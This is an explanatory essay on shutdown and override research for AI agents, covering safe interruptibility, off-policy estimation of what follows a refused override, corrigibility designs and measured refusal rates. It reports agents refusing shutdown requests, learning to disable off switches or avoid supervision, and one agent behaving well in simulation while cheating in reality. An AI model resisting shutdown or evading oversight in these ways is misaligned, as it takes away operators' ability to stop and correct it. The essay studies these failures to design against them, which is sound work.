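# Learning what follows an override that an AI agent almost always obeys

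## Overrides, obedience and learning from another policy's data

An override is a signal from an authorised person or system instructing an AI agent to stop or do something else. The agent may be a robot, or a language model doing a programming job with little supervision. Its operators want the signal to work every time they send it. But an agent that always obeys never produces an example of what happens when it carries on after an override, so predictions of that outcome can't be based on experience. The methods for judging such predictions come mostly from statistics, which deals with the same gap in medical and survey data.

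Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The walk out earns nothing. The designers set a higher reward for carrying because it matters more to them. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to run out, shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns 0 for that trip.

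The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying things and shifting towards whatever has earned more reward. If it treats the shutdowns as part of the job, a trip outside earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5, while sorting earns 0.6. So the robot learns to stay in and sort. The operator didn't intend this and was only keeping the robot out of the rain, but the shutdowns changed which task looked worth doing. If the shutdowns are left out of the calculation, going outside is again the better choice, at 1 against 0.6.

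However, leaving them out means assuming that we already know what the robot would have earned if it had carried on through the rain. It might have earned 1, as on a dry day, or its motors might have shorted and left it earning nothing for a month. In the toy version, carrying a box earns 1 in any weather, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function. Someone building a real robot would need to see rainy trips on which it kept going, but the operator cuts those trips short.

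### The interruption scheme

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each available action based on everything that has happened so far. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, here between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, it is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. For example, if a robot receives a reward of 0.6 each time it sorts a box and γ = 0.5, the policy of sorting boxes forever has a value of 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.2.

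Orseau and Armstrong keep shutdowns out of the task by treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy, imposed on the agent from outside. To the learning algorithm it then looks as if the robot had chosen to stop. Their scheme has an initiation function I, which equals 1 when the history h calls for an interruption and 0 when it doesn't (values in between are possible too). The trigger might be a signal from an operator's remote control, or a sensor reading that puts the robot at the edge of a cliff. There is an interruption policy, π_INT, such as "stop all motion" or "step back from the edge". And there is a number θ between 0 and 1 that limits how often the switch happens. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, its actual behaviour is a mixture:

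$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(h)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

θ is the probability that the agent switches policy once somebody has pressed the button. It is a property of the agent and is easy to confuse with how often people press the button, so a separate remark in the paper explains the difference. If I(h) = 1 whenever an operator sends an override, then θ = 0.99 means that one override in a hundred has no effect and the robot carries on under π. The refusal rate, ε, is the probability that the agent does not follow an override once someone has sent it, so here ε = 1 − θ.

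Designers let the agent refuse some interruptions because always interrupting it in certain situations can prevent it from ever learning the best way to act. The probability that it obeys, θ, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training. The goal is an agent that learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, which Orseau and Armstrong call safe interruptibility.

The equation ε = 1 − θ holds only if every refusal comes from the designers' own random draw. The designers know the probability of each of these *planned refusals* and can record it. Real agents also have *unplanned failures* to follow overrides, such as when a radio link drops or a language model finishes its job before it stops. A designer who sets θ = 0.99 therefore makes the refusal rate at least 1%, and has to measure how much the unplanned failures add.

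### How often current agents refuse

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured the unplanned part for language-model agents. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks and tested how each of seven models responded. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models refused 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers). The highest refusal rate for a single model in a single setting was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

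Four of the seven models never refused in 3,000 tests each on SWE-chat. This doesn't show that ε = 0. If the tests were independent, a model with a true refusal rate of one in ten thousand would still have about a three in four chance of never refusing in 3,000 tests. A model's refusal rate can also change with how the request is presented. When Biyani and colleagues ran the requests as plain text, with no signature to check, the refusal rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from zero to 23.0%.

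The 63,000 tests give a decent estimate of ε, the rate at which agents carry on despite an override. They give no information about what would have happened as a result, because the test setup blocked any commands a refusing agent tried to run.

Official guidance calls for an even smaller ε. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It also cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button and override its output. Read literally, "at any point" means ε = 0, which rules out planned refusals.

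Researchers disagree about how hard it is to build agents that shut down on request. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that the usual arguments for difficulty need much more support than they have. The shortage of data doesn't depend on who is right, and it is worst when the agent is perfectly obedient.

### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Suppose the operator sends the shutdown signal on a rainy trip. Let Y(obey) be the result if the robot follows it and Y(refuse) the result if the robot carries on. Both are defined beforehand, but we observe only one. This framework goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923, and Donald Rubin popularized it in the 1970s. The statistician Paul Holland called the inability to observe both results the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*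 (2016) repeats in its account of the framework. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) adds that the limit is logical and not merely statistical. Better sensors on the robot would not help, because it cannot both stop and carry on during the same trip.

Averages are more tractable. The *outcome of obeying* is the average of Y(obey) over the situations in which operators send overrides, and the *outcome of refusing* is the average of Y(refuse) over those same situations. The difference between them is the effect of the override. The robot's log also contains many trips on which it carried on because the day was dry and nobody told it to stop. Operators send overrides for a reason, so these trips are poor evidence about what would happen if it carried on in the wet.

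Useful evidence about refusing comes from trips on which the operator sent the signal and the robot kept going anyway, but the reason it kept going matters. If a random draw decided, the refused trips resemble the obeyed ones in everything except what the robot did, and their average result is a fair estimate of the outcome of refusing. Statisticians call the requirement *no unmeasured confounding*. In the version given by *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), the action may depend on the recorded context and independent randomness, but on nothing else related to the outcome. In the standard medical example, the data must contain all the information the doctors used to choose the treatment.

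Planned refusals meet this requirement because Orseau and Armstrong draw each interruption independently at every step, but unplanned ones often won't. On SWE-bench Verified, Biyani and colleagues found a refusal rate of 0.3% in the first tenth of a recorded task and 1.2% in the last tenth, and agents more often explained late refusals by saying the work was nearly done. Carrying on with a nearly finished bug fix is probably less harmful than carrying on with one that has left half the files broken. If so, averaging over those refusals would make refusing look safer than it is, unless the analyst knew how far along each task was.

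### Estimating one policy from another's data

This kind of problem is called off-policy evaluation, which Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, define as estimating the value of a target policy from historical data collected under a different policy, the logging policy. Here the logging policy is the agent as it actually runs, which follows an override with probability 1 − ε. The target policy is an imaginary agent that carries on after every override and that nobody intends to deploy. Its average result in the situations where operators send overrides is the outcome of refusing them.

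The usual method gives each recorded case an *importance weight*, which is the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. At ε = 1%, the target policy carries on with probability 1 and the logging policy with probability 0.01, so each refusal gets a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100. The target policy never obeys, so each obeyed override gets a weight of 0 / 0.99 = 0 and drops out.

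Suppose the operator sent the robot 1,000 shutdown signals in the rain and it refused ten of them. It brought the box in on seven of those ten trips, earning 1 each time, and broke down on the other three, earning 0. Each refusal stands for 100 overrides, itself and 99 others that the robot obeyed, so the estimate is (7 × 100 × 1 + 3 × 100 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.7. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for medical researchers, describes the same weighting as duplicating the cases with large weights until they make up a balanced pseudo-population. *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* traces the idea to the survey statisticians Horvitz and Thompson, who weighted each response by the inverse of the probability of observing it.

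A plain average of the ten trips also gives 0.7, and the weights are hardly needed when the refusal rate is the same in every situation. They matter when ε differs between, say, drizzle and downpour, because the refused trips then contain the two kinds of weather in the wrong proportions. In both cases, the estimate depends heavily on a few trips. One more breakdown among the ten would have lowered it from 0.7 to 0.6, and the 990 obeyed signals would not have reduced that drop.

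All of this relies on *overlap*, also called positivity, which means that every action under evaluation must have had a positive probability in each kind of situation. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes it as a requirement that the data cover the area where the target policy would go. A robot that refuses overrides only in drizzle fails this condition because its log contains no trips through a downpour, even though its overall refusal rate is above zero.

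For 10,000 overrides, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Refusal rate ε | Overrides obeyed | Overrides refused | Weight of each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | undefined |

As ε falls, the amount of data on obeying rises slightly and the amount on refusing falls toward zero. Down to the third row, a designer can make up for this by waiting. Collecting 100 refusals takes 10,000 overrides at ε = 1% and 100,000 at ε = 0.1%. The latter is slow, and perhaps too slow for a robot that encounters rain twice a week, but it is possible in principle.

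In the last row, waiting for more data does not help. The weight requires dividing by zero, and *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) warns that the obvious substitute, fitting a model to the observed cases and extrapolating, is prone to error. According to *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy methods, when the two policies do not overlap at all, the data contain no information about rewards in the unsupported region. For example, if the warehouse robot obeys every shutdown, its log will be the same whether it could have worked through rain unharmed or rain would have destroyed it within a minute, however many years it runs.

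A designer who wants both a reliable stop button and an accurate model of refusal needs a small ε for the first and a larger ε for the second. This raises the question of how much anyone can learn about the outcome of refusing as ε approaches zero. When ε is exactly zero, the log can't distinguish the two worlds, so doing so requires something from outside it, such as an assumption. Khan and colleagues assume that average outcomes change only gradually between similar situations, and use this to compute upper and lower limits for the part of the answer where overlap fails.

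## Deciding whether the agent needs to predict refusal

A log without refusals doesn't show what happens after a refusal, but this only matters if someone relies on a prediction of that outcome. How much an agent relies on one depends on how its designers made it obey. The same wrong prediction can lead one agent to ignore its stop button and another to obey just as reliably but choose the wrong job.

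### Agents that compare obeying with refusing

In the simplest design, the agent predicts the total reward from each available action, including following the override, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent that maximises expected reward will carry on wherever doing so has a strictly higher value than shutting down. Whether the agent obeys therefore depends on how the reward it predicts from obeying compares with the reward it predicts from refusing, and because it almost always obeys, it has little data for the second prediction.

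Suppose that obeying is worth 0.6, which the agent knows almost exactly because it has obeyed thousands of times. Refusing is worth 0.4, but the agent's estimate of it has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.3, roughly what it would get by averaging three refusals that each earned 0 or 1. The agent wrongly refuses whenever its estimate exceeds 0.6. This requires an error of more than 0.2, or two thirds of a standard error, which happens about 25% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. A hundred refusals would cut the standard error to about 0.05 and the chance of a wrong refusal to less than one in ten thousand, but at ε = 1% the agent needs 10,000 overrides to collect them.

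The agent is also more likely to correct an overestimate of the value of refusing than an underestimate. If it overestimates, it refuses, sees the result and corrects itself. If it underestimates, it obeys and doesn't see what refusing would have led to, so it keeps the wrong estimate. An agent like this tends to become too pessimistic about refusing, which makes it more obedient but its model less accurate.

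Better data would not make this design safe, because the reward function may be wrong. Operators often send overrides precisely because the reward function omits something. The warehouse robot gets a reward of 0 for shutting down in the rain, so if it correctly predicted a reward of 1 for carrying on, it would refuse every time. Nayebi's proof includes states that people regard as catastrophic but that have a slightly positive reward, and an agent with perfect predictions still has a reason to carry on in those states.

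Nayebi's remedy is to score obedience separately and give it more weight than the task. The full design has five scores: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a simplified version with only the first and last, the agent gets +1 for deferring and −1 for going ahead alone, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. If obedience has a weight of 10 and the task a weight of 1, going ahead alone lowers the weighted obedience score by 20 and can raise the weighted task score by at most 2. An error of 0.3 in the predicted task score is far too small to make up the remaining difference of 18.

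For a single decision with all five scores, Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned scores and the planning. The constant shrinks as the margins grow. However, the obedience score is one of the learned scores, so the agent still has to recognise correctly what counts as obeying. The version of the theorem for many decisions in a row is much narrower than it looks, because it requires each margin to exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor γ. The smallest margin must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), but it can't be larger than the fourth weight, α₄. Both can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives almost no weight to anything past the next step.

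### Agents that act as if nobody will interrupt them again

Under Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an override switches the agent's policy regardless of what the agent expects to gain by continuing, so a wrong prediction can't make the agent refuse. The agent can still learn to avoid places where interruptions happen, as the warehouse robot did.

Their definition of safe interruptibility compares the agent's ordinary policy with the best possible policy at each point in the history that the interrupted agent actually produces. The gap between them is the value of the best policy from then on minus the value of the ordinary policy, both calculated assuming no more interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero over time (or, in a weaker version, if its running average does) while θ, the probability that an interruption succeeds, rises to 1. This must hold whatever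 triggers the interruptions and whatever they force the agent to do.

Orseau and Armstrong show how an agent can fail this test in an environment with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing.

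Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take action a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, an agent that takes action a earns 1 on the first step and at most 0.5 on average on the second, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if it earned 1 on every later step, those steps would add only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, for a total of 1.75. Taking action b forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that treats interruptions as part of the task stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the uninterrupted optimum, however long it trains.

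Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target built from the reward r and the next state s′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

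Q-learning updates its estimates using the action with the highest estimate in the next state, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses a_next, the action the agent actually takes next. When an interruption forces action b in the second state, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led there and ends up choosing b in the first state. The interruption doesn't change Q-learning's target, because action a still has the highest estimate in the second state.

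Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also repair Sarsa by replacing the forced next action in its update with one drawn from the agent's ordinary policy. Safe interruptibility depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one the interruption forced on it. The usual explanation was that Q-learning is off-policy (it can learn about one policy while following another) and Sarsa is on-policy (it learns about the policy it follows). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't explain the difference, because the repaired Sarsa still draws its next action from its current policy, as on-policy algorithms do, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

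Q-learning must still predict refusal. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and in the second state it can try action a only when an interruption fails. The value of carrying on also affects the value of every earlier choice that might lead to an interruption. In the warehouse, let x be the robot's prediction of what it would earn by carrying on through rain. It rains on half of all trips, so the robot values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting whenever x is above 0.2. A robot that puts x at 0.1 will stay indoors, much like one that has learned to avoid the stop button. The switch works whatever x is, so the robot's obedience is unaffected.

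An older approach depends on the same number even more directly. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give the agent a compensatory reward at the moment of the change. This compensation equals the reward the agent could have expected by carrying on, minus the reward it now expects after the change. For a robot that earns 0 after a shutdown, the compensation is x. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on calculating it with the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong, so that it matches what the agent believes it is losing and leaves the agent no motive to seek or avoid the shutdown. If the designers used a separate model that put x at 1.5 while the robot's own model put it at 1, the robot would expect to gain 0.5 from every shutdown and would have a reason to look for rain.

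### Tests with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. The agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Reaching the goal adds 50 to its reward, and each step subtracts 1. The path to the goal runs through a corridor with a tile that, half the time, stops the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer. The highest-scoring policy is to press the button, but the designers want an agent that doesn't.

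Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted, but only after a small change to its code. When an interruption replaced the agent's move left with a forced move up, the agent had to learn from the move up. Otherwise, it would have seemed from the data that moving left gets an agent stuck, and the interruption would have become part of the environment.

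Langlois and Everitt later ran four algorithms on the off-switch test. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. An evolution strategy tries out variations on a whole policy and favours those that earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong had been unsure whether methods like this, which search directly for a high-scoring policy, could easily be made safely interruptible, and this one fails the test in its ordinary form.

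The four algorithms' results were reversed on a smaller version of another test from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank it, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy walked around it. An update that disregards an operator's override also disregards damage to the agent, because in both cases something other than the agent's policy picks the action. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get an agent that avoids damage but not overrides only if they decide which kinds of interference count as changes to the action and which as facts about the environment.

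A further experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows what happens when an agent learns nothing from being stopped. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, proper completion earned 2 and the exploit earned 3. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and, if the simulated agent cheated, aborted the run with a penalty of 3. In each of 100 training runs, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa kept choosing the real task, trying to cheat and getting caught. The evolution strategy learned to behave in simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the most. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that kept getting caught arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

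### Paying the agent as though it had refused

Orseau and Armstrong's approach assumes that the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) drops this assumption. It describes a transformation that turns almost any goal G into a corrigible goal, which Hudson defines as one that gives an agent no incentive to avoid changes that people send through designated channels, including shutdown.

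Every action a now comes in two versions. With a₀, the agent takes the action and refuses any override that arrives during it. With a₁, it takes the same action and accepts. The new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1]$$

where Q_G(s, a₀) is the predicted total reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action, refuses overrides and goes on pursuing G. The last term adds a bonus δ, greater than 0, if the agent accepts. The discount factor is zero, so the agent considers only this one payment. It arrives after the agent has chosen an action and before the action runs, so an operator who stops the action halfway takes nothing away from the agent.

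Hudson argues that letting an agent refuse helps make it obey. If refusing doesn't lower the agent's predicted value, the agent has no use for a way of blocking the signal that does, such as a detour to a button, which wastes time. Refusal is then the only remaining form of resistance, and a small bonus is enough to remove it. The argument fails for any action that blocks the signal without lowering predicted value, and Hudson notes that designers have to make sure that blocking always lowers it.

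Suppose the direct route has a true value of 0.70, the detour to the button has a true value of 0.65, and δ = 0.1. With accurate predictions, the direct route yields 0.70 with refusal and 0.80 with acceptance. If the prediction for the direct route is 0.3 too high, these values become 1.00 and 1.10, and accepting is still better by 0.10. An error of any size cancels out because the same prediction appears in both values. This is a large improvement on the plain reward maximiser, which wrongly refused a quarter of the time with a standard error of 0.3.

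The prediction errors for the direct route and the detour don't cancel. If they are independent, with a standard error of 0.1 each, the difference between the two predictions has a standard error of about 0.14. The true difference is only 0.05, so the agent ranks the two routes in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With two ordinary actions, it would lose only 0.05 each time, which hardly matters. But if the detour disables the shutdown signal, a wrong ranking leads the agent to remove the operator's ability to stop it, without ever refusing an override.

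Hudson's first experiment tested the design on a grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to the goal, only one of which represented a designated channel. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had pushed the matching button, and the agent could also refuse the designated signal. Reaching the goal earned 32, γ was 0.95, and δ was 8. The agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile, walk to the goal and accept any designated shutdown on the way. Hudson compared the transformation with an ordinary agent, with agents that received an extra reward of 2 or 128 for accepting shutdown, and with one that couldn't refuse. He trained each design 64 times with different random seeds. These were the results with both tiles active.

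| Design | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated signal | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary agent | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Refusal impossible | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |

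The acceptance rate of 89.1% is about as high as it could be, since the signal arrived only 90% of the time. When the undesignated tile was already off, the rate was 92.2%. Banning refusal does not ensure that an agent accepts shutdown, because the agent can stop the signal from arriving. The agent that couldn't refuse disabled the designated signal in 62.5% of runs in the first setting and 79.7% in the second, and it accepted a shutdown in 0% and 1.6% of runs, respectively.

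The transformed agent still pushed the button in two of its 64 runs. Hudson doesn't trace the cause, but the agent would do this if it misjudged how the detour compared with the direct route. The poor result for the reward of 128 probably reflects training more than incentives. That reward is four times the value of the goal, so an agent that maximised its total reward would have accepted every shutdown. But all the agents began with 512 practice episodes in which they only refused, and 1,024 further episodes apparently weren't enough to unlearn the habit.

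In the second experiment, an override changed the agent's goal instead of stopping it. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it received a signal 90% of the time, and accepting it switched the agent to picking only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each design with 32 seeds and δ = 2, then tested it on 1,024 random grids at each of three fruit densities. The transformed agent accepted the change in 95% to 98% of cases, while the ordinary agent accepted it in about 5%.

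The agent that could not refuse supervision again avoided it, this time by leaving most supervised fruits unpicked. On the densest grids it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, while the ordinary agent picked 7.8. It also picked fewer ripe fruits, 5.4 against 8.1, so avoiding supervision made it worse at its job. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation on these grids, with 96% acceptance, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

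The transformation prevents errors about refusal from affecting the decision to obey, but it still needs some prediction of refusal, because that prediction makes up most of the reward. To teach the agent this prediction, Hudson's training procedure includes some refusals and shares data between accepting and refusing where both lead to the same result.

How accurate the prediction must be depends on the agent's options. An error matters when one action is much more likely than another to lead to an override, as with going outside in a rainy country or picking supervised fruit. If someone else chooses a language model's programming jobs, and every approach to a job is about equally likely to get the model stopped at a similar point, the error is much the same for each approach and largely cancels when the model compares them. The designer then doesn't need to build an accurate prediction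 into the agent.

### What the overseer needs to know

The people who send overrides still have to find out whether they were right to do so, by comparing the outcome of obeying with the outcome of refusing. The agent's obedience doesn't show whether the override was right. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can shut down every time someone asks and still leave people worse off on average, and an agent that resists can leave them better off.

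Nayebi borrows two further conditions from Carey and Everitt to guarantee that people are no worse off on average. Switching the agent off at the start must do no harm on average, and the overseer must be vigilant. A vigilant overseer switches the agent off whenever they should expect, from what they know, that letting it act would be worse than stopping it. An overseer who has no idea what refusing would lead to can meet this condition only by switching the agent off every time, which is safe but makes the agent useless.

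On the ten rainy trips when the robot refused a shutdown, it delivered seven boxes and broke down three times. If stopping the robot earns and costs nothing, the shutdowns were worthwhile if a breakdown costs more than the value of 7/3 boxes, or about 2.3. But ten trips are also compatible with a true breakdown rate of 10% or 60%. At 10%, a breakdown would have to cost more than 9 boxes to justify the shutdowns, and at 60%, only about 0.7. An operator who knows the cost of a breakdown may therefore still not know whether to keep shutting the robot down.

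The operator has an easier job than the agent, which needs a prediction for a particular trip at the moment of choosing. The operator can start with an average over all overrides, take months to calculate it, and combine the records of many robots. At ε = 1% and two rainy trips a week, one robot refuses about once a year. Fifty such robots produce about fifty refusals a year, which would be enough to estimate a breakdown rate of 30% to within about 13 percentage points.

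## Defining the outcome and recording the data

Each rainy trip so far had one shutdown signal. A real operator whose signal fails will press the button again, so an agent that refuses one override soon receives another, and the outcome depends on whether it refuses that one too. The question "What would have happened if it had carried on?" can therefore mean several things, and a log that can be used to answer one version may be useless for another.

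### Refusing once, refusing always, and no signal at all

Suppose the operator signals twice on each rainy trip, once as the robot leaves the door and again when it reaches the boxes. A robot that stops at either point earns 0, and one that refuses both signals brings in a box 70% of the time. If the robot refuses the first signal and then treats the second as usual, at ε = 1% it has only a 1% chance of refusing the second. Refusing the first signal is then worth 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, while refusing both is worth 0.7.

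If nobody had pressed the button, the result might be different again, because pressing it can affect the result even when the robot ignores it. An operator who sees the robot refuse might run out and cover it with a tarpaulin. Without the tarpaulin, more robots would break down, and the trip might be worth 0.6.

An overseer can use the value of refusing once to judge whether a particular override was worth obeying, assuming the stop button still works afterwards. The same value gives the loss from an isolated planned refusal. Someone deciding whether to fit a stop button, or estimating how much damage a failed radio link could do, needs the value of refusing every override. Hudson's corrigible agent needs something close to this, since its reward is a prediction of what it would earn by refusing. Operators deciding whether to press the button need the result with no signal. Planned refusals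 alone can't supply that result, because each one follows a signal.

Statisticians have worked out the "refuse once" version for phone apps that encourage people to exercise. In a micro-randomised trial, the app decides at random, often hundreds of times per person, whether to send a prompt. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) compares two policies that follow the trial's usual random rule except at one moment. At that moment, the first policy always sends a prompt if the person is eligible, and the second never does. The prompt's estimated effect depends on the usual rule, because that rule still governs every other decision. In one of Qian's examples, prompts in quick succession tire the user, so each prompt does less good when the app sends more of them.

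The robot's result depends on the usual rule in the same way. Raising ε from 1% to 10% raises the value of refusing the first signal from 0.007 to 0.07, although the rain and the robot are the same. A designer who increases compliance during training therefore changes both the quantity under study and the amount of data about it.

The choice also affects how much data the designer needs. At ε = 1%, one trip in 100 includes a refusal of the first signal, but only one in 10,000 includes a refusal of both if the draws are independent. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme makes a new draw at every step, so a robot with twenty steps to take in the rain would finish them on only one trip in 10⁴⁰. To learn about whole trips, the designer has to draw once per trip and apply the result to every signal on it. But the stop button then never works on a trip drawn for refusal, which makes each planned refusal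 more dangerous.

A short enough measurement period avoids the problem. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) points out that the definition doesn't involve the later policy when the outcome arrives before the next decision. For example, whether the motor shorts out before the second signal doesn't depend on how the robot treats that signal. For longer periods, *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) specifies what happens at every later decision in the period, which in that paper is no further treatment. But a short period can miss a lot of what follows. In Qian's reanalysis of HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be more active, early prompts affected habits at the end of the study more than later prompts did.

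### Deleting interrupted episodes

A designer who doesn't want an agent to learn from interruptions might delete every interrupted episode (an episode is one complete run at a task). The remaining episodes are a biased sample, although they look like uninterrupted experience. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to an example that goes roughly as follows.

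An agent starts each episode by choosing action a or action b and receives its reward one step later, so the discount factor γ applies once. With action b, the agent's average reward is 1/2, so b is worth γ/2. With action a, the agent receives 2/3 half the time and otherwise enters a bad state where it receives nothing. The average reward for a is therefore 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and b is the better choice.

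Now suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the bad state, and the designer deletes those episodes. The agent earned 2/3 in every remaining episode with action a, so a appears to be worth 2γ/3, which is twice its true value and more than b is worth. An agent that learns from this log will choose a and be interrupted half the time. More data won't correct the error, because the designer keeps deleting the same kind of episode.

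A few refusals aren't enough to correct the estimate either. If the agent refuses a fraction ε of the interruptions, those episodes stay in the log and the apparent value of a becomes (2γ/3)/(1 + ε). At ε = 1%, this is 0.66γ, and a falls below b only if ε is greater than one third. Giving each refused episode an importance weight of 1/ε = 100 brings the average back to γ/3.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a more limited kind of deletion is sound. They study several agents learning side by side, where interrupting one agent can change the rewards of the others. In one example, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if they pick the same action and 0 if they don't. If an operator often forces one agent's choice, the other agent, which sees only its own actions, learns values that depend on how often the operator intervenes. Their remedy is to flag each interruption to every agent, so that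 each can drop that single step from its data.

Dropping a step is safe if the interruption depends only on the situation and the action, not on what follows, because the remaining steps are then a fair sample of what can follow that action in that situation. Deleting whole episodes breaks this condition, because it also removes the earlier step into the bad state, and the operator interrupted because of where that step led. If the designer drops only the interrupted step, the agent still learns that action a leads to the bad state half the time. It can learn the value of continuing from the bad state only from cases where it refuses the override.

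Operators can violate the condition too. Suppose the log has one entry per minute, and an operator presses the button because the robot skidded twenty seconds earlier. Dropping that minute removes the skid from the data and makes the floor look safer than it is.

### Crediting the wrong action

When an agent chooses to continue and an override stops it, the log can record the result under either the action the agent chose or the action it executed. Suppose a programming agent is about to overwrite a shared database. Stopping gives an average result of 0.8, because a person then finishes the job, and continuing gives 0.2. If the log uses the chosen action and the agent obeys 99% of overrides, "continue" gets a score of 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794. "Stop" gets 0.8, so the recorded difference between them is 0.006, although the true difference is 0.6.

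The figure of 0.794 correctly describes how well things go when the agent *tries* to continue and the override system is working. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be all a designer needs. It treats an automatic filter that replaces unsafe actions as part of the environment, and proves that an agent trained this way does as well in the long run as the best policy that always stays safe. However, the filter has to block every unsafe action and no others, and it has to stay in place after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can come to depend on its filter and do badly without it. In the database example, an agent that has learned the value 0.794 has almost no reason to avoid overwriting the database if the override system ever fails.

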